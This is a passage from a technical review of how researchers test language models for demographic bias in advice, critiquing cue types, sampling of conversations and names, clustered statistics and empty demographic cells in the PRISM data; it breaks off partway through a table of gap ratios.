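This modestly supports the idea that topics stand in for groups, but the breakdown by dataset weakens that support. The fall averaged 21.5% in the Community Alignment data and only 8.7% in PRISM. If topics were standing in for groups, the fall should be larger in PRISM, where people had much more say over what they discussed. Most Community Alignment participants received their opening message at random, according to Neplenbroek and colleagues, so their topics should have had little to do with who they were. Part of the fall may therefore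 come from the method. With hundreds of topics, some will be more common in one group by chance, and adding so many features can also change how strongly ElasticNet shrinks the others.

Group differences were significant about as often in the Community Alignment data (57.3% of comparisons) as in PRISM (56.4%). Smaller gaps can reach significance in the larger dataset, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, assigning most of the opening topics does not seem to have removed the differences between groups. People could still steer the conversation after the opening message, and they wrote in their own style.

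Topic is a good predictor of the advice a particular user will receive, but it explains only part of the small gaps between groups. Whether a tester should subtract that part depends on the claim being tested. Subtracting it leaves out differences that users actually experience, such as a younger user receiving a lower figure because of an earlier conversation about job hunting.

### Instructions and realism

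Neplenbroek and colleagues also told Llama and Qwen to consider possible biases based on the user's characteristics and to keep their advice fair to every group. On political questions, the number of significant group differences in PRISM fell from 16 to 9. On salary questions, it stayed at 18, and the average gap between the most distinct groups went from $334 to $336. If the salary gaps come from topics, an instruction about user characteristics would probably not help. But the result does not prove that topics cause the gaps, because the models may also have failed to follow the instruction.

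Both studies of conversation histories are weakened by a final question unrelated to the conversation before it, a problem the name-swap study avoids. Someone might discuss religion and then, in the next message, ask about a job offer in Washington. Some combinations are contradictory, as when a person living in Africa appears to say that they live in Alabama. Paid participants also wrote the conversations for research, often on an assigned subject. In ordinary use, a question about salary is more likely to follow other messages about work. Users would also phrase it themselves, and their wording could carry further signals about them that a standard question removes.

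## A study that varied one attribute and held two others fixed

Kearney and colleagues used every conversation in PRISM and adjusted for other differences between users afterwards. Weeber and colleagues instead chose a handful of conversations for each group so that the groups matched on two other attributes, and they chose names the same way. Their study shows balanced sampling in practice, including how much the results depend on the few names or conversations a tester ends up with.

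### Six cues and ten user profiles

Each of the ten profiles is defined by a single attribute. There are three genders (female, male and non-binary), four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) and three age groups (18 to 34, 35 to 54, and 55 or over). Weeber and colleagues signalled each profile with six cues and made five versions of each cue. Two of the cues use the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message.

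| Cue | Example or source | What differs between the five versions |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt | "The user's name is ..." | Name and phrasing |
| Name in the user's message | "My name is ..." | Name and phrasing |
| Label in the system prompt | "The user is ..." | Phrasing |
| Label in the user's message | "I am ..." | Phrasing |
| Human conversation | PRISM | Conversation |
| Synthetic conversation | Written by a language model | Conversation |

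One of 1,666 questions, divided into eight tasks, followed the cue. Five tasks cover the areas of Kearney and colleagues' question set (medical, legal, benefits, politics and salary), with 100 questions each. The sixth has 500 medical claims to judge true or false. The seventh has 500 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the author behaved badly, and the score is how often the model agrees with the readers. The eighth has 166 requests to write about a political issue, and a second model rated the stance of each text.

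The seven models were two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, plus GPT-4o mini. Each answered every prompt three times, giving 7 × 1,666 × 6 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 10,495,800 responses with a cue and 34,986 without one, or about 10.5 million in total.

### Where the names and conversations came from

The names came from North Carolina's voter register. Weeber and colleagues kept a name if at least 90% of the voters who had it belonged to one combination of gender and race, such as Black women. They dropped names of three letters or fewer.

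For age, they used the average age of registered voters with each name. This average is probably as poor a guide to the age a name suggests as the birth-record averages that Kamruzzaman and Kim tested.

The register records only women and men, so for the non-binary profile Weeber and colleagues chose unisex names, which are about equally common among both. They acknowledge that many non-binary people do not have a unisex name and that many women and men do. The comparison therefore shows how a model treats a user whose name does not reveal their gender, rather than how it treats a non-binary user.

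The human conversations came from PRISM. When a participant had seen several replies, the researchers kept only the one the participant preferred, and they excluded conversations in which people stated their demographic group. The synthetic conversations came from a dataset they call ImplicitPersona, apparently the GPT-5-generated dataset from *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). In those chats, an invented user asks for help with something like an email and reveals a preference in passing. Some preferences fit the stereotype of the user's group, some contradict it and some are neutral. A random draw of five chats could easily include more stereotypical ones for one group than for another.

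### The reference combinations

For the race comparison, Weeber and colleagues chose five combinations of gender and age and used the same five for every race. They did the equivalent for gender and for age. These are the reference combinations:

| Comparing genders | Comparing races | Comparing age groups |
|---|---|---|
| White, 18–34 | Female, 55 or over | Asian, female |
| Asian, 18–34 | Male, 55 or over | Black, female |
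| Hispanic, 18–34 | Female, 35–54 | White, male |
| White, 35–54 | Male, 35–54 | Hispanic, male |
| Asian, 35–54 | Female, 18–34 | Hispanic, female |

In the race comparison, each racial group has one conversation from each row of the middle column, so each has three women and two men, of whom two are aged 55 or over, two are 35 to 54 and one is younger. In the formula for two attributes, the difference in B is zero for both gender and age, so neither can contribute to a gap between the races. The groups also match exactly on combinations of gender and age. For example, each has one woman and one man aged 55 or over, so if a model treated older women differently, this would affect all four groups alike, unless the treatment also depended on race.

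The gap between two races is then the average of five smaller gaps:

gap = (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅) / 5

Here d₁ is the difference between the answers after the two conversations by women aged 55 or over, d₂ is the difference for men of that age, and so on down the column.

This average covers only those five combinations and weights them equally. Suppose a model recommends $1,000 less to Black users than to White users aged 55 or over, but treats younger users of both races the same. Two of the five combinations are in the older group, so the test would show a gap of $400. In a chatbot service where 10% of users of each race are that old, the average gap would be $100. If the model disadvantaged only Black men aged 18 to 34, the test would show no gap, because the column doesn't include that combination.

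The gender comparison is narrower, using only five of the 12 combinations of race and age. None of the five includes Black users or anyone aged 55 or over, because PRISM has no conversations by non-binary people in those groups. A gender gap from this study is therefore an average over only White, Asian and Hispanic users under 55.

The data also cannot show how the five gaps differ from one another, because each combination has only one conversation per group. A large d₁ could reflect how the model treats older women of that race or something peculiar to one woman's chat. Weeber and colleagues do not analyse combinations of attributes and list this as a limitation.

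The labels are not balanced in this way, since each states one attribute and leaves the other two unspecified. This may partly explain any differences between the results from a label and those from a set of conversations.

### Results by cue

For each cue, task and attribute, Weeber and colleagues ran an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether the averages of several groups differ by more than expected from the spread within the groups. Where the result was significant at the 1% level, a follow-up test identified which pairs of groups differed. Eight tasks and three attributes make 24 comparisons per cue. The counts below come from the published list of pairwise differences.

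| Cue | Gender (of 8) | Race (of 8) | Age (of 8) | Total (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Name in the user's message | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Synthetic conversation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Human conversation | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Label in the system prompt | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Label in the user's message | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 |

Weeber and colleagues give the last total as 20. The discrepancy may come from a comparison that was significant overall but had no significant difference between any single pair.

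Names in the system prompt made almost no difference. Only one of the 24 valid tests was significant at the 1% level, which is consistent with chance, since that many tests would produce at least one false positive 21% of the time. The gaps were also small, at most 1.2 percentage points on the tasks scored in percentages and about $200 in salary.

Labels in the user's message produced much larger gaps than human conversations did, and sometimes gaps in the opposite direction. An asterisk marks a significant difference.

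| Difference | Label in the user's message | Human conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Salary: 55 or over minus 35–54 | +$2,155* | −$666* |
| Advice to seek medical care: 55 or over minus 18–34 | +13.1 points* | +0.3 points |
| Advice to seek medical care: Black minus White | +8.9 points* | +1.3 points* |
| Agreement with forum readers: White minus Black | +4.0 points* | −1.2 points* |
| Agreement with forum readers: male minus non-binary | +7.1 points* | +1.7 points* |
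| Told they qualify for benefits: non-binary minus male | +7.3 points* | +2.3 points* |

Some of the label effects may be sensible inferences. An older applicant probably has more experience, and an older patient with the same symptom may have more reason to see a doctor. Weeber and colleagues also suggest that a model may take "I am 60 years old" as a request to tailor the answer.

Human conversations are the most realistic of the six cues, so the researchers checked whether any other cue reproduced the conversations' results. Another cue gave exactly the same set of differences in only two of the nine significant comparisons. The label in the system prompt did so for gender on the benefits questions, and the name in the system prompt did so for age on the medical questions. The age match depends on the one result for the name cue that could easily be a false positive.

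Requiring an exact match makes the cues look more inconsistent than they are. On medical advice, human conversations produced differences between White users and each of the other three races. Both kinds of label produced the same three differences in the same direction, but also one between Black and Asian users, so the comparison counts as a mismatch. More seriously, in three of the nine comparisons (race and age on the forum posts, and age on salary), at least one significant difference reversed direction when a label replaced the conversations.

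These reversals are compatible with another of the study's results, that answers under different cues were very strongly correlated, at 0.91 to 0.96. The correlations are calculated across questions, and the questions differ far more than the groups do. A model recommends more to a software engineer than to a museum educator whatever the cue, which produces a high correlation even if one cue favours women and another favours men. The researchers also report that all the correlations are significantly below 1, but this is weak evidence that cues matter, because random variation between responses would pull a correlation below 1 even if the model ignored the cues.

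### Class, content and chance

Weeber and colleagues balanced gender, race and age, but they did not control for social class, which affects how people write to chatbots, or for what the conversations were about. They argue that such influences only strengthen the case against relying on a single cue. They are right about that, but the same influences weaken any claim that the nine differences between groups of conversations are effects of gender, race or age.

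With so few conversations, even broad features of the content can differ between groups by chance. About 30% of PRISM conversations come from people who were asked to discuss something controversial. If a tester draws five conversations at random for each of two groups, the number of controversial ones will differ by two or more about 30% of the time.

A single unusual conversation can also move a group's average. If it raises the recommended salary by $5,000, its group's average rises by $1,000. The only significant salary gap from human conversations was the $666 between the two older age groups, and one conversation that shifted the recommended salary by about $3,330 could account for all of it. Neplenbroek and colleagues later found that the most extreme PRISM conversations differ by much more than that.

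Their data also give a rough idea of how large a gap to expect from ordinary conversations. Gemma 3 12B, which both studies tested, recommended salaries that differed by about $1,500 to $1,700 between two typical PRISM conversations. Averaging over five conversations shrinks such differences by a factor of √5, so two groups that the model treats identically would typically end up about $670 to $760 apart. The largest salary gap in the human-conversation data, $666, is no bigger than this. The expected gap across all seven models may be smaller, because a conversation that raises one model's recommendation may lower another's, but the $666 gap is still poor evidence about older users in general.

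### Thousands of answers from five conversations

The ANOVA should have shown that a gap of this size could be chance, but it did not because it treated every answer as independent. According to the paper's description, each group enters the test as a list of all valid responses from all models. On a task with 100 questions, that is 100 × 7 × 3 × 5 = 10,500 answers per group, of which 2,100 follow the same conversation.

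The 2,100 answers are not independent if a conversation influences the answers that follow it. When one person's chat about luxury hotels makes a model more generous, it affects many of the answers at once. The test still treats the answers as 2,100 separate pieces of evidence about the person's group.

Psychologists know the problem from experiments that use photographs of faces to represent racial groups. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) explains that researchers often average each participant's responses over the faces and then test only whether the result would hold for other participants. They don't account for how the result might change with other faces, so they report too many effects that fail to replicate with new ones. The conversations in a bias test play the same role as the faces in these experiments.

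The size of the error depends on how similar the answers within a conversation are. A standard formula from survey research, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to model evaluations, gives the factor by which the variance of an average is too small:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers per conversation and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same conversation. Even a correlation of 0.01 gives 1 + 0.01 × 2,099 ≈ 22. The 10,500 answers would then carry as much information as about 480 independent ones, and the true margin of error would be 4.7 times the reported one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured this effect on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The correct standard error was about three times the naive one, even though there were only about 16 questions per passage.

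In another respect, the ANOVA is too cautious. Every group receives the same questions, so differences between questions cancel out when one group's average is subtracted from another's, but the ANOVA counts them as noise. This extra noise is considerable for a task such as salary, where the right figure varies greatly between jobs, so the simple design effect overstates the net error.

A rough check suggests that the overconfidence is the larger effect for the $666 gap. Suppose the researchers had averaged the answers for each conversation and compared the three age groups using five averages each. The gap would then be significant at the 1% level only if conversations within a group typically varied by less than about $300. Neplenbroek and colleagues' figures for Gemma imply a spread more than four times as large.

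The ANOVA can therefore show that one set of five conversations leads to different answers than the other, and that the difference would probably persist with more responses from the same models. This doesn't establish that other people from the same groups would see the same difference.

This problem affects labels much less. All groups share the same five phrasings, so the effect of a phrasing cancels in the comparison, and the word "Black" is not a sample from a larger population of cues, as one Black user's conversation is. The label results are probably sound as findings about labels. Names have the same problem in principle as conversations, but they shifted the answers so little that it hardly matters.

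This also affects how to interpret the two matches out of nine. Weeber and colleagues take the mismatches as a sign that conclusions depend on the type of cue. But if some of the nine differences come from peculiarities of individual conversations, we shouldn't expect another type of cue to reproduce them, or even another five conversations from the same groups. A second set of human conversations, chosen by the same rules, would help test this. If the two sets disagreed as often as conversations and labels do, the type of cue would not explain the mismatches.

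### More conversations rather than more answers

Asking more questions, testing more models or sampling more responses would not have solved the problem in this study, because it would only have measured the same five conversations per group more precisely. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that when the set of stimuli is fixed, adding participants raises the chance of detecting a real effect only up to a ceiling, which can be low.

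Statistical corrections also need more conversations. Clustered standard errors account for answers that share a source, but they are too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters. The race comparison has 20 conversations in all, and the other two comparisons have 15 each.

The reference combinations allow a paired test, because each conversation in one group has a counterpart in the other. The tester checks whether the five differences d₁ to d₅ are consistently positive or negative. But five pairs are too few, like the six new cases in the pain audit. Even if all five differences had the same sign, the p-value would be 0.0625, which is not significant at the 5% level, let alone the 1% level that Weeber and colleagues used. Reaching the 1% level takes at least eight pairs, and more once the tester corrects for comparing several groups.

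Drawing ten conversations for each reference combination would give 50 conversations per group, keep the balance, and let a tester separate the effect of a combination from the peculiarities of one person's chat. To keep the total number of responses the same, the tester would ask a tenth as many questions after each conversation, which would reduce precision only slightly if conversations are the main source of uncertainty. The supply of suitable conversations limits this design, since every group being compared needs ten in each combination.

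## When some group combinations are missing from the data

PRISM has no conversations for some combinations of attributes. When Weeber and colleagues matched conversations across genders, they found that none of its Black participants and none of its participants aged 55 or over identified as non-binary. A combination with no participants is called an empty cell, and one with very few is called a sparse cell.

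### Counting the non-binary cells

Four ethnic groups and three age bands make 12 cells for non-binary participants. The three cells for Black participants are empty, and so are the four for participants aged 55 or over. The cell for Black participants aged 55 or over is in both sets, so at least six of the 12 cells are empty (3 + 4 − 1).

| Non-binary participants | 18–34 | 35–54 | 55 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
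| Asian | Used | Used | Empty |
| Black | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Hispanic | Used | Not used | Empty |
| White | Used | Used | Empty |

Weeber and colleagues used five of the other six cells. They do not say whether the sixth, Hispanic people aged 35 to 54, contains anyone.

The filled cells are sparse too. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* lists 21 non-binary people among 1,500 participants, 104 of whom completed the survey but had no conversations. Even if all 21 had conversations and each belonged to one of the four ethnic groups, the six cells would average only 3.5 people. Nearly two-thirds of all participants are White, so a cell such as Asian non-binary people aged 35 to 54 may well contain one person.

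The two gaps probably have different causes. If gender identity were unrelated to ethnicity, a group of 21 non-binary participants would include 1.7 Black people on average, and none about 17% of the time. Chance could easily explain the lack of Black non-binary participants, and the 86 participants with no recorded ethnicity might include one. The same calculation for age gives an average of 4.2 people aged 55 or over and less than a 1% chance of none. Older participants were evidently less likely to identify as non-binary, so a larger sample of the same kind would probably fill the cells for younger Black non-binary people before those for older non-binary people.

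### What the gender comparison leaves out

The women and men in the study come from the same five combinations, so the comparison between them also leaves out Black and older users, although PRISM's data did not require this. The study's race comparison uses conversations by Black women in every age band and by Black men aged 35 or over, and a separate comparison of women with men could have included those conversations. The researchers also used the same combinations for the names, although North Carolina's voter register lists many Black and older people.

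Weeber and colleagues write that the limited choice "should not be a disadvantage", because the other two attributes still stay constant. Matching the groups on ethnicity and age does prevent those attributes from confounding the comparison, but it cannot reveal an effect that occurs only outside the five combinations.

Suppose 20% of each gender among a chatbot's users are 55 or over, about the same share as in PRISM. The table shows invented salary gaps. A minus sign means women receive less than men.

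| Gap under 55 | Gap at 55 or over | Gap in the test | Average gap over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$3,000 | $0 | −$600 |
| +$500 | −$3,000 | +$500 | −$200 |
| −$1,000 | $0 | −$1,000 | −$800 |

In the first row, the model recommends $3,000 less for older women, but the test does not detect this. In the second, the test finds an advantage for women, although women receive less on average.

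### Two attributes that almost always occur together

Missing combinations can also make it impossible to separate the effects of two attributes. Kearney and colleagues left ethnicity out of their analysis of birth region because, they report, nearly all Black participants in PRISM are from Africa and nearly all participants from Africa are Black.

A regression with both attributes would have this form:

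salary = baseline + a × Black + b × African + remainder

Suppose a regression includes the variables "Black" and "African", each coded 1 for people who have the attribute and 0 for everyone else, and every participant has either both attributes or neither. If the model recommends $400 less on average to those with both, the regression can establish only that the two effects add up to −$400. The effect could be −$400 for being Black and $0 for being African, the reverse, or +$600 for one and −$1,000 for the other, and all of these fit the data equally well. Adding more people with both attributes or neither would not separate the two effects.

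A few exceptions make the calculation possible but imprecise. In a sample of 1,000 people, for example, 95 might be Black and African, 5 Black but not African, 5 African but not Black, and 895 neither. The regression then relies mainly on the ten people with only one of the attributes to separate the two effects. The margin of error for each effect is about three times as wide as it would be if the attributes were unrelated, and narrowing it to that width would take about nine times as many people.

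The overlap also affects the results for ethnicity, because Kearney and colleagues did not control for region in that analysis. They found that both models gave more conservative answers to Black users than to White users. This difference could partly be due to South Africans, who make up most of PRISM's African participants and may discuss different topics or write a different variety of English.

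Ethnicity and region may overlap less in PRISM than Kearney and colleagues describe. PRISM's US sample of 386 people was meant to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. A close match would include some 40 to 50 Black Americans, a third or more of PRISM's 122 Black participants. Counting the participants in each combination of ethnicity and region would show whether the data can separate the two.

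### The same gaps in lists of names

Name records also have empty cells. For example, a voter register that records only women and men has no data for any group combination that includes non-binary people.

Strict selection rules leave more group combinations empty. Suppose a tester wants names for which at least 90% of bearers share one gender, one ethnicity and one age band. A name whose bearers are 95% female, 95% Black and 95% under 35 fails if the three attributes are independent among its bearers, because only 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 86% of them are Black women under 35. It would need about 96.5% on each attribute to pass.

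Weeber and colleagues kept more names by not applying their 90% threshold to age. They used each name's average age instead, which is a weaker signal of a person's age because a name with an average age of 45 may belong mostly to 25-year-olds and 65-year-olds. For some group combinations, even a loose rule finds almost no names, as Johfre found when searching for first names that suggest both old age and Blackness.

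### Limiting the claim to shared cells

The most cautious response is to report results only for cells that contain people from every group. Weeber and colleagues could describe their gender gaps as gaps among Asian, Hispanic and White users under 55. This requires no assumptions about the missing people, but the results don't cover them, and readers may assume that an untested cell has no problem.

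*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what such a limit can miss. The researchers invented 10,000 Indian people, each with a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socio-economic status, religion and caste. Language models rated every person on 82 questionnaire items about traits such as extraversion and anxiety. The main test for interactions covered only the 738 pairs of attribute values that at least 50 people shared, which left out 47 pairs of caste and socio-economic status. The researchers then changed only the caste and socio-economic labels in otherwise identical descriptions. The two attributes interacted in 12 of the 13 open models, which the main test had lacked the data to detect.

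### Assuming no interaction

A tester can estimate the result for a missing combination by extrapolating from related groups. Suppose a model recommends $100,000 to men under 55, $103,000 to men aged 55 or over and $99,000 to non-binary users under 55. If the effect of gender is the same at every age, the estimate for non-binary users aged 55 or over is $99,000 + $103,000 − $100,000 = $102,000.

Kearney and colleagues make this assumption in their regressions without stating it. The regressions have no interaction terms, so the single estimate for non-binary users applies equally to those who are Black and those who are older, even though PRISM includes neither group.

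The assumption is hardest to check where the tester needs it, because a check would require people in the empty cell. Evidence from other data is moderately encouraging. Averaged over the 13 open models, Rahul and colleagues found interactions in 3.0% of the 738 pairs when they combined the questionnaire answers into nine trait scores, and in 7.5% when they kept the answers separate.

But the interactions were spread unevenly, and in every model the largest were between gender identity and sexual orientation. In DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the second-strongest interaction in the separate answers was for transgender senior citizens, a group close to the one missing from PRISM. This result concerns transgender rather than non-binary people, and personality ratings rather than advice, but it still makes it risky to assume that a gender effect found among younger people also holds for older ones.

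Extrapolation cannot separate Black from African participants either, because it calculates one cell from three others. When two attributes overlap completely, only two of the four cells contain any participants.

### Partial pooling

For sparse cells, a tester can combine the little data in the cell with data from the others. A multilevel model, which treats the cells as members of one larger collection, does this by pulling each cell's average towards the overall average. Statisticians call this partial pooling. In the version that Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) derive in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*,

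estimate = overall average + w × (cell average − overall average)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is the typical spread of the true cell averages, σ is the typical spread of individual results within a cell, and n is the number of results in the cell. The weight w is small when the cell has little data or the cells are thought to be similar.

In an invented example, the overall average salary recommendation is $100,000, τ is $500 and σ is $1,500. Each conversation comes from a different person. The table shows the estimates for an empty cell and for cells of different sizes that all have an observed average of $98,500.

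| Conversations in the cell | Weight on the cell's own average | Estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $100,000 | $500 |
| 3 | 25% | $99,625 | $433 |
| 9 | 50% | $99,250 | $354 |
| 81 | 90% | $98,650 | $158 |

With three conversations, the cell's own average would have a typical error of $866, twice that of the pooled estimate. For the empty cell, the model returns the overall average. The $500 error in that row depends entirely on the assumption that the missing people resemble the others.

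A more elaborate model pulls each cell's estimate towards a prediction based on the cell's attributes, rather than towards the overall average. If the prediction includes no interactions, the estimate for an empty cell amounts to the extrapolation described above. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, point out that the assumptions of such models matter most in the smallest groups, because estimates for those groups rely most on data from other groups.

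Herlihy and colleagues tested partial pooling on hospital records, where they could compare the estimates with the true values. They trained a simple model to predict which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days, then measured its performance for 32 combinations of race, age and gender. They repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 from the full set of 73,988 admissions. In these samples, eight of the 32 groups had fewer than ten patients. Pooled estimates were much more accurate than separate averages, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) also found that a multilevel model predicted outcomes for intersecting groups better than raw frequencies on every dataset tested, although another method always did better than both.

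These are good results for sparse cells, but they concern older kinds of prediction model, not chatbots' advice. They also describe accuracy averaged over many groups. Pooling can worsen the estimate for a group that really is unusual, and an auditor most wants to find such groups. In Herlihy and colleagues' second test, speech recognition systems made the most errors for Black men and the fewest for White women. Pooling moved the estimates for both groups towards the average, which made the disparity look smaller.

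Pooling is also an unreliable way to detect interactions. Rahul and colleagues built datasets with no interactions, rounded the answers to a questionnaire scale and applied a standard multilevel method from epidemiology. It flagged at least one interaction in 29 of 30 datasets. Rounding creates a few small interactions, which explains some of these flags, but the researchers' own method flagged any in only 20% of 150 rounded datasets.

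### Merging categories

Merging categories makes each cell broader, so fewer cells are empty. Every study that uses PRISM already relies on some merging, because participants described their ethnicity in their own words and the dataset's creators sorted the 264 different answers into a handful of groups. Kearney and colleagues chose the broadest available version of each attribute to keep their groups large.

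A tester who merges categories assumes that the model treats the merged people alike, or at least that each group being compared has the same mix of them. Suppose the tester merges the two older age bands into "35 or over", so that the non-binary cells no longer look empty. About 40% of PRISM participants in the merged band are 55 or over, but none of the non-binary ones are. If 40% of the men in the band are also 55 or over, and a model recommends $2,000 more to users of that age, the men will average $800 more than the non-binary users even if gender has no effect. Merging the bands has brought back the confounding by age that the narrower bands removed.

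Merging groups into a broader category can also hide differences between them. In the surname test by Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo, GPT-4o-mini predicted higher mathematics scores for boys with Chinese surnames than for boys with Indian ones, and a single "Asian" category would have averaged the two. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can match a country's average while being wrong about every group in it, because the errors cancel out.

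### Recruiting the missing people

Only recruiting new participants adds real evidence about an empty cell. If they were recruited at random, about one in 880 would be both Black and non-binary, assuming PRISM's rates and no relationship between gender identity and ethnicity. PRISM budgeted roughly £9.90 per person, so each such participant would cost about £8,700. Inviting people by gender, ethnicity and age instead would cost about £600 in pay for ten people in each of the six empty cells, provided the recruitment platform has enough of them.

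Returning to the original participants does not solve the problem. The follow-up study *PRISM-X* (2026) has 530 participants, of whom only five are non-binary.

Targeted recruitment would also help separate ethnicity from region. In the invented sample of 1,000, adding 45 Black people from outside Africa and 45 Africans who are not Black would cut the margin of error by almost two-thirds, while adding 90 people in the original proportions would cut it by about 4%. PRISM's recruitment platform, Prolific, could supply Black people from outside Africa more easily than a broad range of Africans, since all 6,584 of its eligible workers in Africa were in South Africa.

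Collecting new conversations introduces another confounder. PRISM's participants talked to the chatbots available in late 2023. If the conversations with older non-binary people came from 2026 and all the others from 2023, differences in date and chatbot would look like an effect of gender. To avoid this, the tester would also need to recruit women and men of the same ages and ethnicities at the same time.

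Recruiting also assumes that the people who sign up write much as others in their group do, and a larger sample does not make this more likely. Kawano and colleagues demonstrated the problem with the satisfaction ratings in PRISM. They drew samples in which replies that participants had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the rest, then analysed the samples as if they were random. As the samples grew, the error in average satisfaction persisted while the margins of error shrank, so the estimated range increasingly excluded the true value.

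### Generating synthetic conversations

A language model can write a conversation for any cell, including one with no real people in it. Synthetic records have improved estimates for small groups in tabular data. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) reports that they gave much more accurate performance estimates for intersecting groups in the Adult census dataset than the real test data did alone. But a conversation contains far more information than a row of census data, and a generator has no examples to learn from when a cell is empty.

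The tester has to assume that the synthetic chats resemble those that real people in the cell would write, but evidence suggests that synthetic text often exaggerates. Weeber and colleagues cite a study by Venkit and colleagues in which language models writing personal profiles overused racial markers and culturally coded language compared with people, which led to stereotyping. Stereotypes can enter even when a model only sorts people into groups. When the PRISM team first used GPT-4 Turbo to categorise participants' descriptions of their ethnicity, it classed people who had written "american" as White, and the researchers had to check the labels by hand.

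Synthetic chats also seem to reveal more about the user than real ones do. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that a large model struggled to identify users' groups from real conversations, and they contrast this with earlier work in which models did so accurately from synthetic ones. According to Kearney and colleagues, the earlier researchers produced those chats by explicitly asking a model to encode the user's social identity. A test that uses such chats may show how a model reacts to a stereotype of an older non-binary person, which could differ greatly from how it reacts to an actual person in that group.

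Using synthetic conversations only for the empty cells would add another confounder, because those cells would differ from the rest in who wrote the text. It is better to generate conversations for every cell and, where real ones exist, check that both kinds lead to the same gaps. Weeber and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this check. Human conversations produced significant differences between groups in nine comparisons, and synthetic conversations reproduced exactly the same set of differences in at most one of them. With only five conversations per group, some mismatches are expected by chance, so a proper check would need many more conversations of both kinds in the cells that have real data.

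## Four kinds of cue for the same group, and different verdicts

Weeber and colleagues found that different cues for the same group often led to different conclusions. But they used only five names or conversations per group, so chance could explain some of the disagreement. Tonneau and colleagues made a similar comparison with at least 100 names or conversations for each race, so a single unusual one affects the results much less. They compared Black users with White users and women with men in a US setting.

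### The same questions with four kinds of cue

Tonneau and colleagues took 501 questions on health, salaries and the law from Kearney and colleagues' set and expanded them to 14,440. For example, they combined 185 descriptions of symptoms with 24 ways of asking whether to seek care. They then added the cues, which produced 14.8 million prompts.

| Cue | Versions | What changes in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
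| First name | 50 names per combination of race and gender, from each of three databases | A memory note gives the user's name |
| Conversation history | 50 conversations per combination, from each of two datasets | An earlier chat comes before the question |
| Stated label | 23 wordings | A memory note states the user's race, gender or both |
| Dialect | One translation of each question | The question itself is in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) |

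The histories came from PRISM and the Community Alignment Dataset. The Community Alignment conversations came in sets of four that shared an opening message, with one conversation for each combination of race and gender. The PRISM conversations matched only in structure, such as the number of turns, so their topics could differ between groups.

For the dialect cue, a native speaker of AAVE checked all 546 translated phrases that make up the questions and corrected two. The translations kept every number and were about as long as the originals, but some replaced city names with nicknames, such as Chi-Town for Chicago.

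The models were Llama 3.1 8B, the fully open-source OLMo-2 7B and GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off. The two smaller models generated three responses to each prompt, and GPT-5.2 generated one.

### Do different cues shift the answers in the same way?

If names and dialect both affect answers by leading the model to infer that the user is Black, they should shift the answers to the same questions by similar amounts. To test this, Tonneau and colleagues calculated a shift for each question, the average answer with the cue minus the answer without any cue. They then correlated the shifts from one cue with those from another.

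| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two name lists, same race | 0.99 |
| Two sources of conversations, same race | 0.92 |
| Names and stated labels, same race | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other kinds of cue, same race | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |
| All pairs of different kinds of cue, same race | 0.66 |
| Black and White users, same kind of cue | 0.98 |

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that how a tester signals race affects a model's answers more than which race the tester signals. This is probably right, but the correlations are weaker evidence for it than they look.

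As in Weeber and colleagues' study, a high correlation can hide a gap between the groups. If a model recommended exactly $1,000 less under every Black name than under every White name, the two sets of shifts would still correlate perfectly.

The other problem is that every shift for a question subtracts the same no-cue answer, which varies at random. An unusually high no-cue answer makes the shifts for all the cues low together, so they correlate even if no cue has any effect. In that case the expected correlation is

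1 / √((1 + 1/n)(1 + 1/m))

where n and m are the numbers of responses averaged for the two cues, per no-cue response. Each race has 100 names per list, so two lists would correlate at 0.99 even if the model ignored names completely. That is the figure the study found.

Each question has only one dialect version, so by the same calculation, names and dialect would correlate at only 0.70 if neither cue had an effect. Dialect therefore looks so different partly because its averages are noisier. There are 100 conversations per race, enough that conversations and names would correlate at 0.99 if neither cue had an effect. The actual correlation between conversations and other cues is about 0.70, which is good evidence that conversations change the answers differently from the other cues.

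A smaller test provides better evidence. GPT-5.2 answered 150 questions per task five times under each of eight conditions, one of which had no cue. Its average salary recommendation ranged from $81,700 to $93,600 depending on the condition, while the standard deviation across repeated runs of the same condition was at most $676. The share of health answers that advised seeking care ranged from 72% to 92%.

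### When the gap changes direction

Tonneau and colleagues divided the average answer for Black users by the average for White users, and did the same for women and men. A ratio of 1 means no gap, and a ratio of 0.95 for race means that Black users received 5% lower salaries or 5% fewer "yes" answers. The table shows the lowest and highest ratios across the cues.

| Task and model | Black users / White users | Women / men |
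|---|---|---|
| Health, GPT-5.2 | 0.993 to 1.077 | 0.985 to 1.001 |
| Health, Llama | 0.983 to 1.025 | 0.977 to 1.007 |
| Health, OLMo-2 | 1.001 to 1.075 | 0.994 to 1.007 |
| Legal, GPT-5.2 | 0.959 to 1.024 | 0.989 to 1.019 |
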